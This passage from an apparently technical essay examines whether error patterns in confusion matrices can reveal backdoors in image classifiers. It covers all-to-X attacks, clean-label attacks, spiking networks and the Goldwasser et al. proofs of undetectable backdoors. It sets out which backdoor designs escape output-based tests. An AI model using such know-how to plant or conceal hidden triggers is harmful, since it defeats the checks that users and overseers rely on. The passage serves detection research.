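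If such a backdoor leaks, the extra errors should fall in one cell of the confusion matrix. Suppose a clean network with ten classes makes 500 errors, spread evenly, and the backdoor adds 15 errors in which images of the source class get the target label. The number of errors on the target label rises from 50 to 65, but it would have to reach 71 to stand out. Within the source class, about 21 of the 65 errors now fall on the target label, and 18 would be enough to stand out. The tester therefore has to check the errors for each true class separately, but a natural confusion between two classes looks much like a planted backdoor in this check.

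*T-Backdoor* (2026) studies networks that compute with brief pulses and reports accuracy separately for source classes. The networks classified event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images, and the backdoor had three source classes. A network backdoored with one of the triggers labelled 67.1% of all clean recordings correctly, but only 49.7% of those from the source classes. If the test set contained equal numbers of recordings from each class, the three source classes produced about 46% of the errors.

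A leak limited to the source classes would produce this pattern, but those classes may also be harder to classify. In the standard numbering they are automobiles, birds and cats, and clean networks often mislabel cats. Telling the two explanations apart would require a clean network trained on the same recordings and a count of the wrong labels.

This backdoor was also less selective than the one in *Demon in the Variant*. Depending on the trigger, it activated on 79–84% of triggered recordings from the source class and 27–41% of those from other classes.

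### Several targets or none

An attacker can also divide the source classes among a few target labels or use a different trigger for each target. Each label stands out less when more labels share a leak. The table uses the earlier example of a network with 500 errors. The backdoor causes 50 of them, and the other 450 are assumed to spread evenly. A label needs 69 errors to stand out.

| Number of target labels | Errors on each target label | Errors on each other label |
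|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 45 |
| 2 | 70 | 45 |
| 3 | 62 | 45 |
| 5 | 55 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A backdoor with one target label is obvious. If it has two, each would reach the threshold only a little more than half the time, and if it has three or more, nothing unusual would appear in most samples.

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that all-to-X attacks, which earlier work largely overlooked, can reach high success rates, contrary to what researchers had believed. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that can make the model give any label to any input. Because the attacker has no fixed target label, there is no reason to expect errors caused by the backdoor to favour one label.

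Some backdoors have no target label. Gu and colleagues built one that gave road signs random wrong labels when the trigger was present, and it worked on more than 98% of triggered signs. If such a backdoor also affected clean images, it would spread errors across all the labels. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 83.2%, and on clean warning signs from 91.0% to 87.1%, while accuracy on clean stop signs stayed at 87.8%.

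A backdoor can also lose its target label when someone reuses the network. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American road signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which have five categories instead of three. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, compared with 72.7% for a network that had started from a clean American one. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the clean network's was 70.2%. The retraining had replaced the output layer, so the attacker's original labels no longer existed, but the trigger still caused errors in all five categories.

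### Labels that lose errors

A backdoor may also make its target label rarer, as Wang and colleagues found in object detectors whose backdoor hides objects of a chosen class.

A tester can look for a label that gets too few errors, but this test needs more errors in total. With ten labels and an even reference, four errors out of six on one label are enough to raise an alarm. A label that gets no errors is suspicious only if the network makes at least 51, because a given label gets none of 50 errors by chance about 0.5% of the time, and the tester has ten labels to examine. With 43 labels, the minimum rises to 287.

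### Poisoned images with correct labels

Clean-label attacks alter only correctly labelled images of the target class. They leave the label counts unchanged, so class frequency gives no reason to expect extra errors on the target label. Such errors can still occur if some clean images happen to resemble the trigger.

A backdoor may even reduce the number of errors that fall on the target label, because fewer of the unaltered training images carry that label. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, altered 30% of the threes in a set of handwritten digits. Threes then made up about 7.2% of the unaltered training images, and each other digit about 10.3%. This shortage matters only if the network recognises the altered images by their trigger rather than by their content.

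Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, provide some evidence that networks rely on the trigger in this way. Adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures mostly failed, because the network could recognise the pictures without it. Even when they added the trigger to a quarter of the target class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes. When they used pictures that were harder to recognise, 75 were enough for the attack to succeed more than half the time for half of the classes. The network's loss on these pictures without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so it had not learned to recognise them by their content.

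In most of these experiments, the backdoor had no visible effect on accuracy, which stayed at about 92% with the usual random cropping and flipping of training images and 87% without it. In the exception, Turner and colleagues altered every training image of the target class, and the network mislabelled the entire class unless the trigger was present.

On the CIFAR-10 test set, that means 1,000 errors from the target class. The other nine classes would add 720 if their accuracy stayed at 92%. Few or none of these 1,720 errors would have the target label, since the network would give it only to images with the trigger. The mislabelled images would probably get the labels of similar classes. If the target were "airplane", for example, the network might label many airplanes "ship" or "bird", and the tester would find a dominant label that was not the target.

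The same effect may explain the 84.48% accuracy that *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* reports for a sinusoidal trigger on CIFAR-10. Barni and colleagues introduced this attack, which later papers call SIG. If the poisoning rate was 10%, as for the other backdoor in that comparison, an attacker who altered only target-class images would have had to alter all of them, because each class is a tenth of the data. A network that otherwise matched the clean accuracy of 93.65% but misclassified every image of one class would score about 84.3%. If this is what happened, nearly all of the nine-point loss comes from target-class images that the network gave other labels, and none of it from other images that it gave the target label.

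There is little evidence about lower poisoning rates. Barni and colleagues altered up to 40% of the target class, and their digit networks remained more than 97% accurate on clean images, compared with 99% for a clean network. The loss could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to almost two percentage points. They warn that altering too many images makes the network rely on the trigger instead of the real features of the class, which fits what Turner and colleagues found. Neither paper reports the number of errors for each label.

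### Limits set by the task

With only two classes, the top-label share is always at least 50%, and a high share is often normal. Suppose a bank tests a loan classifier on 1,000 applications, 700 of which deserve approval. If the classifier gets 10% of each group wrong, it wrongly declines 70 applicants and wrongly approves 30. "Decline" then has 70% of the errors, even though the error rate is the same for both groups. The bank could also change that share by approving loans at a lower score, without altering the classifier's weights.

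The rows of the confusion matrix don't help a bank whose classifier has only two classes, because each class has only one possible wrong label. An all-to-all backdoor swaps the two labels, and a backdoor with one target label affects only inputs from the other class. The bank can compare the classifier's two error rates with those of clean models, but the errors have no further pattern to examine.

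Accurate models create a different problem because they make so few errors. The traffic-sign network of Niu and colleagues, with 43 classes and an accuracy of 99.36%, would make 64 errors on 10,000 images. A label would need only seven of them to stand out against an even spread, so a strong leak to one target might still be visible. But each class would have only one or two errors. With 1,806 possible pairs of true class and wrong label, it would not be unusual for a class's two errors to fall on the same label by chance, so a tester would be unlikely to find an all-to-all or source-specific backdoor.

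Extra errors help less when there are hundreds of labels. With 200 classes and 1,800 errors, each class has about nine errors spread over 199 wrong labels. Four of the nine would have to fall on the same label before a tester could call the pattern significant, and ordinary confusion between similar classes could easily produce that many. A shortage of errors on a label that the backdoor suppresses would be significant only if the label received none, when about nine would be expected.

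### Backdoors that no test of outputs can find

More data and better statistics would ease some of these difficulties, but they would not help against the backdoors described in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper proves that a malicious supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want.

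The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Much of internet security depends on this assumption. The proof also assumes that the tester doesn't have the key and has realistic computing power (formally, the test must run in polynomial time). A tester with unlimited time could in principle find the backdoor.

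If a tester runs both versions on the same clean images, or on the same million noisy ones, and the label totals differ, the two versions must have labeled at least one image differently. Under the theorem, the tester has only a negligible probability of finding such an image. The backdoored version therefore makes the same errors as the original on the same images, and has a dominant label only if the original does. This applies to ordinary errors and to any that a tester can provoke through queries.

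This result does not cover tests that use the network's weights, such as disturbing its neurons or sending random vectors into its last layer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple types of model, those that use random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. No efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model of either type from a clean one, even if the tester has all of the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about hidden structures in random graphs cannot be solved efficiently. It is not known whether the same is possible for the deep networks in common use.

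Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume it may have a backdoor. They therefore consider ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Further training is unreliable, because their first kind of backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to every input can work, but only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Too much noise would make the classifier useless.

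The theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are. An attacker who only poisons the training data has much less control over the finished network than the proofs require. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably fail to meet their stronger standard, because earlier research had found traces of poisoned examples in networks' internal features. Poisoned networks also often behave differently from clean ones when a tester perturbs their inputs, whereas Hong and colleagues saw no bias towards the target label in networks they backdoored by editing the weights. The theorems leave open whether a count of errors would expose a poisoned network.
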